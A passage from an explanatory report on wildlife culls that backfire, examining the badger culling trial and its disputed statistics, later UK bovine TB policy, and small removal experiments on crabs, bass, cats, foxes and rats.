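The risk to cattle depends roughly on the number of badgers, the share of them that are infected, and the number of herds each one comes near. Suppose a cull kills 70% of the badgers in an area, but the survivors are one and a half times as likely to be infected and come near twice as many herds. The risk is then 0.3 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.9 of what it was, a reduction of only 10%. Suppose also that just outside the cull area there are as many badgers as before, but they are 10% more likely to be infected and come near 20% more herds, so the risk there rises by 32%. These invented figures show how a cull could slightly reduce the risk inside its boundary while increasing it just outside.

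Studies of badgers support several of these steps. *Culling-Induced Changes in Badger (Meles meles) Behaviour, Social Organisation and the Epidemiology of Bovine Tuberculosis* (2011) compared badgers before and after a cull. Badgers still rarely moved between groups after the cull, but they did so significantly more often than before, usually joining groups that had lost members. In unculled neighbouring groups, the share of badgers with detectable infection rose from 1% to 14%. The increase tended to be larger in groups that badgers had joined or left. The laboratory method misses many infections, but it would have done so both before and after the cull, so it is unlikely to explain the rise.

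Around the trial areas, ecologists found that badgers in culled populations had larger ranges, mixed more and were more often infected, and that each infected badger could come into contact with more herds. Changes in the ranging of individual badgers were poorly documented, so for *Effect of culling on individual badger Meles meles behaviour*, Ham, Donnelly and colleagues (2019) fitted badgers with GPS collars.

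The last step, from badgers to cattle, is the least certain. *Comparing Badger (Meles meles) Management Strategies for Reducing Tuberculosis Incidence in Cattle* (2012), a simulation study, says the precise mechanisms by which disturbed badgers increase disease in cattle are unknown. The simulation therefore included the effect as an assumption. After a simulated cull, badgers moved into emptied territories, and infection passed between neighbouring groups as easily as within them, up to two territories beyond the boundary. Such a model can help compare policies, but it can't provide independent evidence that the effect exists.

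The timing of the effects on cattle fits the explanation fairly well. Mills and colleagues describe a hypothesis for why the harm faded in the second part of their re-evaluation, which covers neighbouring land. Badgers that leave their group usually settle nearby, so repeated culls may use up the local supply of newcomers and leave the remaining badgers in a fairly stable arrangement. The increase in cattle TB outside the culled areas disappeared once culling stopped.

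The spatial pattern fits less well. If badgers near the boundary caused the harm, one might expect it to decline steadily with distance. Over the culling years and the following 30 months, Jenkins and colleagues estimated that breakdowns were 18% lower in the first half-kilometre outside the boundary, 36% higher in the second, 3% lower in the third and 14% higher in the fourth. Only the 36% increase was statistically significant, and one such result in four tests is not very surprising.

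### Area and edge

Since a cull may help inside its boundary and do harm just outside, its overall effect depends on how much land lies on each side. A circle with a radius of R km has an area of πR², and a ring 2 km wide around it has an area of 4π(R + 1). Doubling the radius quadruples the inside but less than doubles the ring. If culling reduces breakdowns by a fraction b inside and increases them by a fraction h in the ring, and the land is otherwise the same, it reduces the total only if

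bR² > 4h(R + 1).

The next table uses Jenkins and colleagues' estimates for the whole culling period, b = 0.232 and h = 0.245. It assumes five years of culling and, as they did, 1.25 herds per km² and 0.08 breakdowns per herd per year.

| Culled circle | Ring around it | Breakdowns prevented inside | Extra breakdowns in the ring | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 35 km² | 1.2 | 4.3 | 3.1 more |
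| 50 km² | 63 km² | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 more |
| 100 km² | 83 km² | 11.6 | 10.2 | 1.4 fewer |
| 150 km² | 99 km² | 17.4 | 12.1 | 5.3 fewer |
| 1,000 km² | 237 km² | 116.0 | 29.0 | 87.0 fewer |

The break-even size is about 80 km², but the area's shape also matters. A strip 5 km wide and 20 km long has the same area as the 100 km² circle but has 113 km² of land within 2 km of it, so the same cull would cause about two more breakdowns than it prevented. A coast or large river along the boundary should help, because badgers can't easily cross it. In the Four Areas Trial in Ireland, researchers chose culling areas with such barriers, and cattle TB fell by 51% to 68% over five years. That trial had neither random assignment nor unculled areas for comparison. More farmers gave access to their land than in the randomised trial, and the snares probably caught more badgers than cage traps would have,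 so the barriers may explain only part of the difference in results.

The break-even size also depends on the period analysed. With the estimates published in 2006, it is about 156 km². When Jenkins and colleagues included the two and a half years after culling in which they could still detect a benefit, it fell to 17 km², although they could rule out a net increase only for circles larger than 141 km².

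By one estimate, culling 150 km² for five years would prevent about 23 of the 187 cattle TB breakdowns expected there and in the surrounding ring over seven and a half years. That would save about £610,000, but the culls would cost £2.14 million with cage traps or £1.35 million with snares or gas. So even a cull that reduced breakdowns could be a poor use of money.

Whether the harm in the ring is a side effect or part of a backfire depends on the metric. It is a side effect for farmers inside the culled area who want less TB on their own land, but for a government that wants less TB in the whole county, it can turn an apparent success into a failure. The investigators would have missed the harm if they had counted breakdowns only inside the proactive areas.

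Each reactive cull covered a small patch around an affected farm, so most of the culled land was near the edge of the cull. Much of the surrounding land was still within the 100 km² trial area, where the investigators were counting TB outbreaks in cattle. This may be why reactive culling looked harmful within its trial areas while proactive culling did not, although the two also differed in how many badgers they removed.

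### From the trial to the end of culling

The scientists who ran the trial judged that killing badgers could make "no meaningful contribution" to controlling the disease in British cattle (quoted by a Scottish MP in Hansard, 2025). They found a benefit inside the culled areas, but it was too small to outweigh the harm outside them and the cost. In 2008 the environment secretary decided against culling in England.

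A later government disagreed, and the farming industry began licensed culls in 2013. By July 2025, 73 licences had covered almost 33,000 km², and the culls had killed 247,278 badgers. The aim was to leave no more than 30% of the original population. Contractors shot most of the badgers in the open at night instead of trapping them first. The licences eventually covered almost all of the high-risk part of England, so relatively little land lay just outside a cull.

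These areas were not assigned at random, and Donnelly, Bento and colleagues (2015), in *Exploration of the power of routine surveillance data to assess the impacts*, warned early on that this would make the culls harder to evaluate than the trial. Godfray and colleagues review several attempts to evaluate them. Downs and co-authors found that, after four years, breakdowns were 51% to 62% lower in the Gloucestershire cull area than in similar unculled places, and 26% to 36% lower in Somerset. They found no sign of perturbation in the surrounding land, where breakdowns fell in Gloucestershire and did not change significantly in Somerset. Birch and co-authors compared changes before and after culling across 52 areas and estimated a 56% reduction in confirmed breakdowns.

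Those reductions are much larger than the trial's, but culling was only one of several measures. From 2017, herds with confirmed breakdowns in culled areas also had to take a more sensitive blood test, which identified an estimated 19,580 infected cattle by 2021. Langton and co-authors, who compared culled with unculled parts of the high-risk area each year, found no effect of culling. Godfray and colleagues consider that comparison unconvincing, because most of the culled areas were in their first or second year and culling tended to start where TB was worst. They conclude that the measures together reduced TB, that culling probably contributed, and that no statistical method can determine how much.

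Licensed culling in England has ended. Natural England, which issued the licences, confirmed that it would not renew the last one, ShootingUK's *Badger cull ends* (2026) reported in August. The government adopted a new bovine TB strategy on 5 November, and there had been no culling for TB control that year, according to FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered in a year* (2026). The strategy keeps the goal of eradicating the disease from England by 2038, mainly through better cattle testing and a cattle vaccine that ministers hope to introduce by 2030. New breakdowns had fallen by 22% over the previous year, but the number of cattle slaughtered in the high-risk area had risen by 4%. It is too early to tell from these figures what effect ending the cull has had, especially if the effects of culling last for years, as they did after the trial.

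Wales has no widespread culling either. Its government is developing a targeted approach that combines testing and vaccinating badgers with the possible removal of infected ones (Case, 2026, *Wales explores targeted badger removal in bovine TB shake-up*). Northern Ireland began a pilot of a similar method, known as test, vaccinate or remove (Case, 2026, *Badger TB testing and cull trial begins in Northern Ireland*). Field teams trap badgers, test them on the spot, kill those that test positive and vaccinate the rest.

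The method removes far fewer badgers than a cull, so it should disturb their groups less, and vaccination alone does not seem to change how far badgers range. An earlier trial in County Down, from 2014 to 2018, reduced the share of infected badgers from 14% to 2%, but its effect on cattle was unclear. Godfray and colleagues suggest that most herd breakdowns there came from other cattle, in which case even a very successful badger programme could have little effect on the number of breakdowns, which is what matters to farmers.

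### The dispute over the statistics

Doubts about the trial became prominent in 2024. *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* (Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the trial's published data and found insufficient evidence that proactive culling had any effect in or around the culled areas. The trial had cost about £49 million, and a lot of later research and policy relied on its estimates.

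The main disagreement is about how to allow for the number of herds. The 2006 analysis used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, with the equation

log μ = t + βC + θ log B + γ log H.

Here μ is the expected number of confirmed breakdowns in an area. C is 1 if the area was culled and 0 if not, B is the number of herds at the start, and H is the number of confirmed breakdowns in the three years before culling. The constant t differs between triplets, so the equation compares areas within triplets. The estimate of β was −0.207, which corresponds to a reduction of 18.7%.

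The estimate of θ was 0.05. Taken by itself, this means that doubling the number of herds would hardly change the number of breakdowns. Torgerson and colleagues do not find this credible and argue that analysts should fix θ at 1, so that breakdowns are proportional to herds. With that change and an adjustment for extra variation in the counts, the estimated reduction shrinks to 13.6%, with an interval from a 31.3% reduction to an 8.6% increase.

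Mills and colleagues reply that proportionality is a strong assumption and that it is better to estimate θ from the data. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, answer that the original model has no meaningful increase with herd numbers, proportional or otherwise.

That criticism seems too strong, because H is also a count. An area with twice as many herds and the same rate of disease would normally have had twice as many past breakdowns too. With the original estimates of θ and γ, which sum to 1.24, doubling both B and H multiplies the expected breakdowns by about 2.4. With θ fixed at 1, γ is 0.74 and the multiple is about 3.3. Neither model predicts that breakdowns would simply double, and the proposed correction is further from doing so than the original.

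Torgerson and colleagues also object that the original model estimates 13 parameters from 20 data points, so it may fit chance patterns in the data. They compare models by AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. AICc adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to an older score, the AIC, where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. A 14-parameter version of the original model has an AIC of 133, against 152 for their preferred model, which has four parameters and leaves out culling. The added penalty is 84 points for the larger model and about 3 for the smaller, so their AICc scores are 217 and 154, and the smaller model now ranks better.

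The smaller model therefore does better on this measure almost entirely because of the small-sample penalty. A heavy penalty is reasonable with so few data points, but nine of the parameters are there because the investigators matched the areas in triplets and randomised within them. A model without those parameters doesn't account for the matching. Mills and colleagues add that they aim to estimate the effect of culling, and that the model that predicts best is not always the right one for this. Their version of the original model does best on a different score, the BIC.

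They also fitted Bayesian models, which give probabilities for the effect itself. In the models that fitted well, the probability of a benefit inside the culled areas was between 91.2% and 99.5%, and the probability of harm on neighbouring land was between 93.2% and 98.3%. Torgerson and colleagues report errors in five of the eight Bayesian models in each paper. In some, the code left out the adjustment for herd numbers that was listed in the tables. When Torgerson and colleagues restored it in one model for the neighbouring land, the estimated increase fell from 26.6% to 9.7%, with a substantial probability of a decrease. If they are right about the code, the original probabilities should carry little weight.

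The other disagreement is about which breakdowns to count. Neither side finds a clear effect of culling on total breakdowns, which include the unconfirmed ones. Torgerson and colleagues argue that the total is the better measure, because the skin test almost never gives a false positive while ordinary meat inspection finds only about 46% of infected animals. They therefore consider most unconfirmed cases to be real infections that inspectors missed. Their interval for the effect on total breakdowns runs from a 22.7% reduction to a 9.7% increase, so it doesn't rule out a benefit as large as the one in the 2006 paper. Godfray and colleagues regard the choice of measure as unresolved.

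The panel led by Godfray also did its own reanalysis. Christl Donnelly, who had helped to run the trial, stood down from the panel before this review, and Bernard Silverman took over as its statistician. The panel accepted that rates are more natural than counts but thought the critics should have modelled each herd's odds of having a breakdown. It compared those odds with the odds in the three years before culling. Culling multiplied the odds by about 0.75, which reduced the share of herds with a breakdown from 37.7% to 31.1%, a relative reduction of 17.5% (interval 3.1% to 30.3%).

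The panel concluded that the trial provides some evidence of a benefit, but weaker evidence than the first analyses suggested. One reason for caution is that adding culling to the model improved its AICc by only 0.3 points. Another is that the method records only whether each herd had a breakdown, although a herd can have more than one over several years. The panel applied this model only inside the culled areas, so it did not test the harm outside them in the same way.

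More reanalysis may not bring agreement. Mark Brewer, a statistician who reviewed the 2025 paper by Torgerson and colleagues, said it was naive to treat any one group's analysis as sufficient and called for an investigation involving all parties, according to Vet Times (2025). The campaign site The Badger Crowd describes two reviews that appeared online in November 2026 in *Two new systematic reviews of badgers and bovine TB control science* (2026). According to the site, one review covers 25 field studies and 17 simulation models and finds the case for intervening against badgers statistically weak, while the other disputes the genetic evidence that badgers infect cattle. Godfray and colleagues consider that evidence an important addition to the trial.

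### What randomisation settles

Randomisation prevented the investigators from choosing, even unconsciously, to cull where TB was about to fall, but it could not make the two areas in each of the ten pairs equal. In triplet H, the culled area had 63 herds and 23 past breakdowns, while the unculled area had 130 herds and 22 past breakdowns. TB was therefore about twice as common per herd in the culled area before the cull. During the trial, the culled area's TB rate was again more than twice as high, the worst result for culling in any triplet, but most of that difference existed before culling began.

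Some adjustment is therefore necessary, and the totals for the ten pairs show how much depends on it:

| | Culled areas | Unculled areas |
|---|---|---|
| Herds at the start | 1,201 | 1,268 |
| Confirmed breakdowns in the three years before | 259 | 254 |
| Confirmed breakdowns from the first cull to September 2005 | 404 | 478 |

The culled areas had 15% fewer breakdowns than the unculled areas, 11% fewer per herd, and 17% fewer relative to their past breakdowns. By the last measure, culled areas did better in eight of the ten triplets. If culling had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. *Local Cattle and Badger Populations Affect the Risk of Confirmed Tuberculosis* (Vial, Johnston and Donnelly, 2011) analysed individual herds and found that those in unculled areas were 19% more likely to have a confirmed breakdown, but this difference was also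 not statistically significant (p = 0.07). A modest benefit inside the culled areas is more likely than no benefit, and the trial makes a large benefit improbable for culls of this kind.

The evidence of harm outside the culled areas is weaker. The rate of confirmed breakdowns per herd was 10% higher near culled areas than near unculled ones (307 among 953 herds, compared with 263 among 898). The rate was higher near the culled area in five triplets and lower in the other five. The 28.8% increase appears only after adjustment for triplet, herd numbers and past breakdowns. The case for a perturbation effect therefore depends heavily on the reactive arm and the studies of badgers.

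Whether proactive culling did more good than harm depends on the choice of model. For a circle of 100 km² over five years, with the same herds and background rate as before, the 2006 estimates imply about 2.6 more breakdowns than without culling, counting both the culled area and the land around it. A model that assumes breakdowns are proportional to the number of herds gives a 13.6% reduction inside the culled area and a 9.8% increase outside, neither statistically significant, which implies about 2.7 fewer breakdowns overall.

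## Controlled removals of crabs, bass, cats, foxes and rats

The badger trial covered thirty areas of land and still left room for dispute. Most experiments on removing animals are far smaller. Five of them involved removing crabs from a Californian lagoon, bass from a lake in New York State, cats from Tasmanian forest, foxes from around a French city and rats from alleys in Vancouver. Each time, something that removal is supposed to reduce went up. Each experiment had between one and five culled sites, so they are a poor guide to how often removals backfire. They are more useful for working out how it happens, because the researchers could look closely at the animals that remained.

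### Green crabs in Seadrift Lagoon

Seadrift's green crab population increased thirty-fold between 2013 and 2014, to about 300,000, with no similar increase in the four nearby bays. But trapping was not the only possible cause. Green crabs spend their first weeks floating in the sea, so larvae might have drifted in from elsewhere.

Grosholz and colleagues used genetic data to check whether larvae had arrived from elsewhere. The lagoon's crabs were substantially isolated from other populations, so most of the new crabs had probably hatched in the lagoon. The team also tested cannibalism in mesocosms, enclosures that imitate natural conditions on a small scale. Adults ate recruits, the young crabs that had recently joined the population. How much they ate depended on the crabs' sizes, but cannibalism could be enough to control the number of recruits.

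Few reported backfires have this much evidence behind them. The main weakness is that the trapping was done in only one lagoon, so some other event confined to Seadrift in 2014 could have contributed. The mesocosms show that adults can keep the young in check, but not that the loss of adults accounts for the whole thirty-fold rise. Kerlin, in *When 'Eradicated' Species Bounce Back with a Vengeance*, an article from the University of California, Davis, says the explosion was due "in part" to cannibalism.

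The size of the backfire depends on which years are included. If the population fell steadily from 125,000 in 2009 to 10,000 in 2013, it averaged about 106,000 over the six years to 2014. That is slightly below the starting number, although the 2014 count was 2.4 times the starting number. Many of the crabs in 2014 were presumably small and may have eaten less than the same number of adults.

The team later gave up on removing every crab. With help from residents, it switched to what it calls functional eradication, which means keeping a species scarce enough to protect native wildlife but not so scarce that its young multiply unchecked. Kerlin reports that Grosholz's advice to other managers is "Don't try to get them all". That makes sense where adults suppress the young and trappers can't catch the last few animals. It is too strong as a general rule, because a population that has been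 completely removed cannot rebound, and the species is slow to return to an isolated site.

### Smallmouth bass in Little Moose Lake

In the 1940s, people introduced smallmouth bass, a predatory fish that anglers prize, to Little Moose Lake in the Adirondack Mountains. Small native fish then became scarce along the shore. In 2000, researchers from Cornell University began removing the bass, mostly by stunning them with an electric current from a boat. Weidel, Josephson and Kraft (2011), in *Littoral Fish Community Response to Smallmouth Bass Removal from an Adirondack Lake*, report that they removed 47,682 bass from the 271-hectare lake in six years.

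The researchers counted the remaining bass in two ways and got different results. Snorkellers swam fixed stretches of shore each summer and saw 92% fewer bass in 2001 than in 1999. The boat crew surveyed the whole shoreline each spring, before that year's main removal. After the programme began, the crew caught fewer bass longer than 200 mm, but no fewer small bass.

Weidel and colleagues suggest that the timing of the counts explains this. The snorkellers counted after the spring removal had taken out many young fish, and by the following spring a new generation had replaced those fish. The same happens in the Ricker model, where a culled population can look smaller just after the cull and larger just before the next one.

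Native fish did much better at first. Within two years, six native species near the shore were between 4 and 90 times as abundant as before, probably because only large bass eat many fish, while smaller ones live mainly on crayfish and other invertebrates. The researchers also tied small creek chub to lines in shallow water, and predators attacked a smaller share of them as the removal went on. The programme was therefore succeeding by the metric that mattered to the lake's managers, even though it had already failed by another, the number of young bass.

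After seven years, the total number of bass had risen as well. Zipkin, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Overcompensatory response of a smallmouth bass (Micropterus dolomieu) population to harvest*, attribute this mainly to immature fish. They used 54 years of data from a lake in Ontario to build a model with separate life stages and find out when harvesting would increase a bass population. In the model, this could happen if each spawning fish produced many recruits when spawners were few, juveniles survived well and fish matured fairly quickly. It could also happen with slightly fewer recruits if three-year-olds matured fast and adults survived well. The model makes it plausible that the removal caused the increase at Little Moose, but it cannot rule out other causes.

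Weidel and colleagues originally had a comparison lake, but in the first year their handling and tagging killed so many of its bass that they had to drop it. They therefore describe what changed after the removal began, but don't say that the removal definitely caused it. They do point out that the native fish responded quickly and strongly, and that the lake's chemistry stayed the same.

The programme ran for about 25 years, long enough for the fish to evolve. *Eradication efforts catalyze rapid evolution in an invasive predatory fish* (2025), a study led by Liam Zarri, found that removal had nearly doubled the bass's annual death rate. Even so, the lake held more bass than at the start, and most of them were young and matured early. DNA samples from 2000 and 2019 differed greatly in three parts of the genome associated with faster growth and earlier maturity. Bass that matured late tended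 to die before they could spawn, so the genes of early breeders spread.

Evolution of this kind can add to overcompensation. The Ricker model treats r, the rate at which uncrowded animals multiply, as fixed for a species, but the cull at Little Moose seems to have raised it. A manager who measured r correctly in 2000 could therefore have been using the wrong figure by 2019. Matson reports in *Cornell research contains unexpected lessons for managing invasive fish* that the team removed up to a quarter of the lake's bass each year. If K is 1,000 and managers remove a quarter of the animals each year, the count settles at 1,078 when r is 1.5 and at 1,142 when r is 2.

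The bass also became warier. Detmer, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term removal increases risk aversion of a widely introduced predatory fish*, measured how close a threat could come before a fish fled. According to Matson, bass in Little Moose fled from people much sooner than bass in other lakes. Wary fish are harder to catch, so catches can fall even if the population doesn't. The US Geological Survey (USGS) notes that the researchers' catch rates rose after a few years, so this bias cannot explain what happened here.

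Over two decades, the benefits for native fish became less clear. Matson writes that most species increased in the first years but that later trends varied, and that lake trout, which the programme was largely meant to help, took longest to show any improvement. Climate change is already reducing the cold water that trout need, and it may also have helped young bass survive. Without a comparison lake, it is therefore hard to tell how much of the long-term increase in bass came from the removal.

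Pete McIntyre, who leads the Cornell team, blames the cull's predictability. He says that following the same script every year drives evolution, according to *Evolution in Fast Forward* (2025), an article from NE CASC, the regional climate centre that helped to fund the work. Stephanie Green, an ecologist who was not involved, suggested varying the timing and frequency of the culls, according to Scientific American's *Evolution Shocks Scientists in an Electric Battle against Invasive Bass*. The team was considering this in 2025.

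### Feral cats in Tasmania, and ferrets on Rathlin

Bass in a lake can replace their losses only by breeding or surviving better, but in open country animals can also move in from elsewhere. Lazenby, Mooney and Dickman (2015), in *Effects of low-level culling of feral cats in open populations*, trapped and removed cats for 13 months at two forest sites in southern Tasmania and left two other sites alone. They monitored the cats with automatic cameras and could recognise individuals.

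Cameras showed that the number of cats rose during the cull, although trap catches fell as it went on, which made it look successful. The minimum number of cats known to be alive at the culled sites was between 75% and 211% higher during the cull than before or after it. Lazenby and colleagues think new cats probably moved in after the trappers removed dominant residents. According to an article in The Conversation, the newcomers did not enter the traps.

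To see how the traps could mislead, write the catch per night as qN, where N is the number of cats and q is the chance that a given cat enters a trap that night. Trappers can infer N from their catches only if q stays the same. Suppose a forest has ten resident cats, each with a 5% chance of capture per night, so the traps catch a cat every two nights. The trappers remove eight of them, and twenty cautious newcomers arrive, each with a 0.5% chance of capture. The traps now catch one cat every five nights. Catches have fallen by 60%, while the number of cats has risen from 10 to 22. (These numbers are invented.)

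Biologists often estimate a population from how much catches fall as animals are removed. If catches per net fall to a quarter after a crew has removed 750 fish, the method implies that the lake originally held 1,000. *Effects of fish stocking and removal on plankton communities and trophic status* applied this method to trout in a lake in the Tatra Mountains, where crews removed 5,453 fish between 2021 and 2023. Catch rates fell by a factor of between 3 and 11, depending on the species and the type of net. From this the researchers estimated that the lake had held 6,330 brown trout, of which the crews had removed about three-quarters. The method is reasonable in a lake because few new fish can enter, but it would still go wrong if the surviving trout had learned to avoid nets. In a Tasmanian forest, where new cats kept arriving and avoided the traps, it would have implied that the population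 was nearly gone.

The total number of animals killed is even less informative than the catch rate. The number remaining after a cull equals

N₁ = N₀ + births + arrivals − natural deaths − departures − kills.

A large number of kills does not determine N₁, because the cull may also change every other term except N₀. People who defend a cull by saying that dead animals can do no more damage are assuming that those terms stay fixed. The Conversation calls this a fallacy and gives the example of the state of Victoria's fox bounty scheme, which did not measure how many foxes were left.

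The Tasmanian result comes from only two culled sites. Turnover can also inflate a count of individual cats, since a resident photographed early in the cull and the newcomer that replaced it may both be counted, although the camera-based measures of activity rose too. Numbers were lower again after the cull, so the increase may have been temporary. The cull was also light, whereas demographic studies suggest that hunters would have to remove, on average, more than 57% of a cat population every year to reduce it.

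Later work gives the result some support. In the Flinders Ranges of South Australia, trappers removed 40 cats in two months, but cameras detected cats as often as before. *Raiders of the last ark* (2021) used data from the four Tasmanian sites to study the small native mammals that cats eat. It estimated that halving cat density would increase swamp rats by 25% and long-tailed mice by 10%. However, swamp rats survived best where cat numbers were stable, and the paper calls current culling methods in these forests ineffective and "potentially even counterproductive". Light trapping therefore does not seem to reduce cat numbers, although a reduction would help native mammals.

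The Conversation describes a similar case in a study on Rathlin, an island off Northern Ireland, where removing feral ferrets doubled their population, apparently because young animals moved in from surrounding land and survived when they would normally have died. In 2021 a partnership led by the RSPB, a bird conservation charity, began trying to remove every ferret on the island, using thermal drones and a detection dog. The Irish Times' *Rathlin Island sees feral ferrets eradicated for the first time* (2026) reported in March that the island was free of ferrets after a five-year effort that cost £4.5 million.

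RSPB's *A World-First as Rathlin Island Achieves Historic Ferret Eradication* reports that Manx shearwaters had already bred on Rathlin in 2025, for the first time in more than two decades. Clearing a whole island removes the animals that could otherwise recolonise the cleared parts, so newcomers can arrive only by sea and the team can guard the harbour.

### Foxes around Nancy

The tapeworm *Echinococcus multilocularis* lives in the intestines of foxes, which spread its eggs in their droppings. People who swallow the eggs can develop alveolar echinococcosis, a dangerous liver disease. In 2006 the city of Nancy, in eastern France, wanted to protect its residents by paying trappers to kill foxes, and researchers designed a trial to test whether this would work.

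*Urban control of Echinococcus multilocularis in France*, by Comte, Raton and colleagues, describes a study area covering everything within 20 km of the city. Shooters killed foxes at night from cars in the northern half, while hunting continued as usual in the southern half. From October to April each year, the researchers examined the intestines of foxes from both halves for worms.

The final results appeared in 2017 in *Echinococcus multilocularis management by fox culling*. In four years the shooters killed 776 foxes over 693 km², working about 1,700 hours and driving about 15,000 km. The fox population did not fall. The share of foxes with the tapeworm rose from 40% to 55%, but stayed about the same in the neighbouring area without extra culling. If the number of foxes was unchanged, the culled area ended with about 38% more infected foxes than it started with.

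The proposed explanation is that young foxes moved into the gaps and contaminated the area with heavily infected droppings. The paper presents immigration and local breeding only as the best hypothesis for why the population held up. An influx of young foxes should have made the population younger, but the researchers found no significant change in its age structure.

The results looked quite different halfway through the trial. Between the first and second years, infection fell from 39% to 31% in the north and from 45% to 40% in the south. Night counts of foxes fell by about 20% in the north and 8% in the south. On those figures, the cull might have helped slightly, though Comte and colleagues already judged it to be not very effective.

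The harm may have taken years to build up, or infection rates may vary a lot from year to year. Sampling error alone can be large. If researchers find worms in 40 of 100 foxes tested, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 30% to 50%.

The trial had one culled area and one unculled area, so any other difference that developed between them could explain the result. *Westward Spread of Echinococcus multilocularis in Foxes, France, 2005–2010* (Combes, Comte and colleagues, 2012) found that the parasite was more widespread than people had thought and was spreading west in those years. Infection could have been rising in the north for reasons unrelated to shooting, although the stable rate in the neighbouring unculled area makes a broad regional rise less likely.

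The final paper recommends baits that contain a worming drug, but these also have a mixed record. After five treatments in and around Annemasse, infection fell from 13.3% to 2.1%, but around Pontarlier the researchers could not detect a change. But baits leave the resident foxes in place, so they should not create gaps for newcomers.

### Rats in Vancouver

The concern in Vancouver was *Leptospira interrogans*, a bacterium that rats shed in their urine and that can cause kidney failure in people. For *Effects of Culling on Leptospira interrogans Carriage by Rats*, Lee, Byers and colleagues (2018) studied 12 sites of three neighbouring blocks each in a poor inner-city neighbourhood. They randomly chose five sites for culling and kept seven as controls.

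For two weeks the team trapped rats at every site, tested their urine, tagged them and let them go. For the next two weeks it killed every rat it trapped in the central block of each of the five culling sites, and continued to release rats everywhere else. It then took the traps away for at least three weeks before testing rats for another two. Rats caught in the culled blocks after the cull had 9.55 times the odds of carrying the bacterium, compared with rats caught before it. The odds did not change significantly in the control blocks or in the blocks next to the culled ones.

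About 15% of the rats in the study carried the bacterium. For a rat with a 15% chance of infection before the cull, an odds ratio of 9.55 implies a chance of about 63% afterwards, which is about four times as high, not 9.55 times. The confidence interval runs from 1.75 to 78.31, which corresponds to a chance of between 24% and 93%. It is so wide because the team caught only 39 rats in the culled blocks after the cull.

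Lee and colleagues suggest that killing dominant rats led the others to fight over rank and infect one another. In their data, heavier rats and rats with wounds were more likely to be carriers. An earlier survey of a similar neighbourhood, *Ecology of Leptospira interrogans in Norway Rats*, also linked infection to weight and, less certainly, to bite wounds. But if extra fighting had spread the infection through bites, adjusting for wounds should have reduced the estimated effect of culling. Instead, the estimate rose from 8.67 to 9.55 after adjustment for wounds and weight.

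Another possible explanation is that other rats replaced the ones killed. Only seven rats were caught both before and after the cull, and the main analysis left them out. The experiment therefore compares different groups of rats, and cannot show that any survivor caught the infection because of the cull. Infected rats might have moved in from elsewhere, or might have already lived in the block but entered the traps only after others had died. In the earlier survey, infection rates ranged from 0 to 66.7% across blocks, so a few newcomers from a heavily infected block could have made a large difference. Lee and colleagues' model accounts for lasting differences between blocks but not for movement between them.

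The risk to people depends on the number of infected rats they might meet, which is the number of rats multiplied by the share infected. Lee and colleagues could not measure how many rats remained. If the share infected rose from 15% to 63%, the cull would have had to remove about three-quarters of the rats to keep the number of infected rats the same. If the true effect was at the bottom of the confidence interval, removing a little over a third would have been enough. The experiment found a higher risk per rat, but it did not establish whether the cull increased the risk to residents.

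The same cull may have reduced another infection, *Bartonella*, which fleas spread. *Culling of Urban Norway Rats and Carriage of Bartonella spp. Bacteria* (Byers, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that, after the cull, blood tests found *Bartonella* in 2 of 41 rats (5%) in the culled blocks, compared with 22% in the control blocks. The researchers suggest that fleas may have had less chance to pass it on because fewer rats were sharing nests.

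Seasonal variation in *Bartonella* complicates that comparison, because the team caught no rats in winter before the cull but many after it. Adjusted for season and other factors, the odds of infection rose by a factor of 2.68 in the control blocks, 7.26 in the neighbouring blocks and 2.03 in the culled blocks. The increase in the culled blocks was not statistically significant, and Byers and colleagues conclude that culling may have prevented an increase. But the confidence interval for the culled blocks runs from 0.22 to 15.41, so the odds there could have risen as much as in the other blocks, or more.

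### Comparing the designs

One rough way to compare these experiments is by how easily chance could have produced their results. If culling had no effect and two of four sites were picked at random for culling, the two sites with the largest increases would be the culled ones one time in six, because there are six possible pairs. With only four sites, that probability stays the same however large the increases are. The last column of the table gives this probability for each design.

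| Animals removed | What increased | Proposed mechanism | Evidence for the mechanism | Culled and unculled sites | Chance of the most extreme result by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabs | Number of crabs | Released juveniles | Cannibalism experiments; genetic isolation | 1 and 4 | 1 in 5 |
| Bass | Number of bass, mainly young | Released juveniles, later also evolution | Sizes of fish; changes in DNA | 1 and 0 | No comparison possible |
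| Cats | Number of cats | Immigration | New individuals on camera | 2 and 2 | 1 in 6 |
| Foxes | Share with tapeworm | Immigration and more movement by young foxes | Indirect; no change in age structure | 1 and 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Rats | Odds of carrying *Leptospira* | Changed contacts | Indirect; link with weight and wounds | 5 and 7, chosen at random | 1 in 792 |

For comparison, the ten matched pairs of culled and unculled areas in the badger trial give 1 in 1,024. The column overstates the evidence from most of the experiments, since only the Vancouver team reports choosing its sites at random. In one respect it understates the evidence from the crab study, because it ignores the size of the effect. Populations often double from one year to the next on their own, but a thirty-fold jump in one bay out of five, the year after trappers had removed most of the adults, is hard to attribute to ordinary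 variation.

The Vancouver experiment has the best design, but the mechanism behind its result is one of the least certain. The crab study directly tested how the rebound happened, though it had only one treated site. A manager needs to know the mechanism to decide what to do next. If the new animals are the offspring of survivors, culling a wider area won't prevent the rebound, though sparing some adults might. If they are coming from outside, the manager can cull a wider area, build a barrier or, on an island, remove the whole population. Counting the animals doesn't show where they came from, but tags or genetic samples taken before the cull often do.

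## Coyote, wolf, cougar and vampire bat control in operation

Most predator control is routine: officials and landowners kill animals for years without setting aside similar land where none are killed. Their records cover whole states and decades, but most of the killing happens where animals or damage are already common.

Suppose one county has 100 coyotes, another has 20, and each coyote takes one lamb a year. Before lambing, agents shoot 30 coyotes in the first county and none in the second. The first county then loses 70 lambs and the second loses 20. Each coyote shot saved a lamb, but a comparison of the two counties would show more losses where more coyotes were killed. This is reverse causation, in which the damage, or the number of coyotes causing it, leads to the killing.

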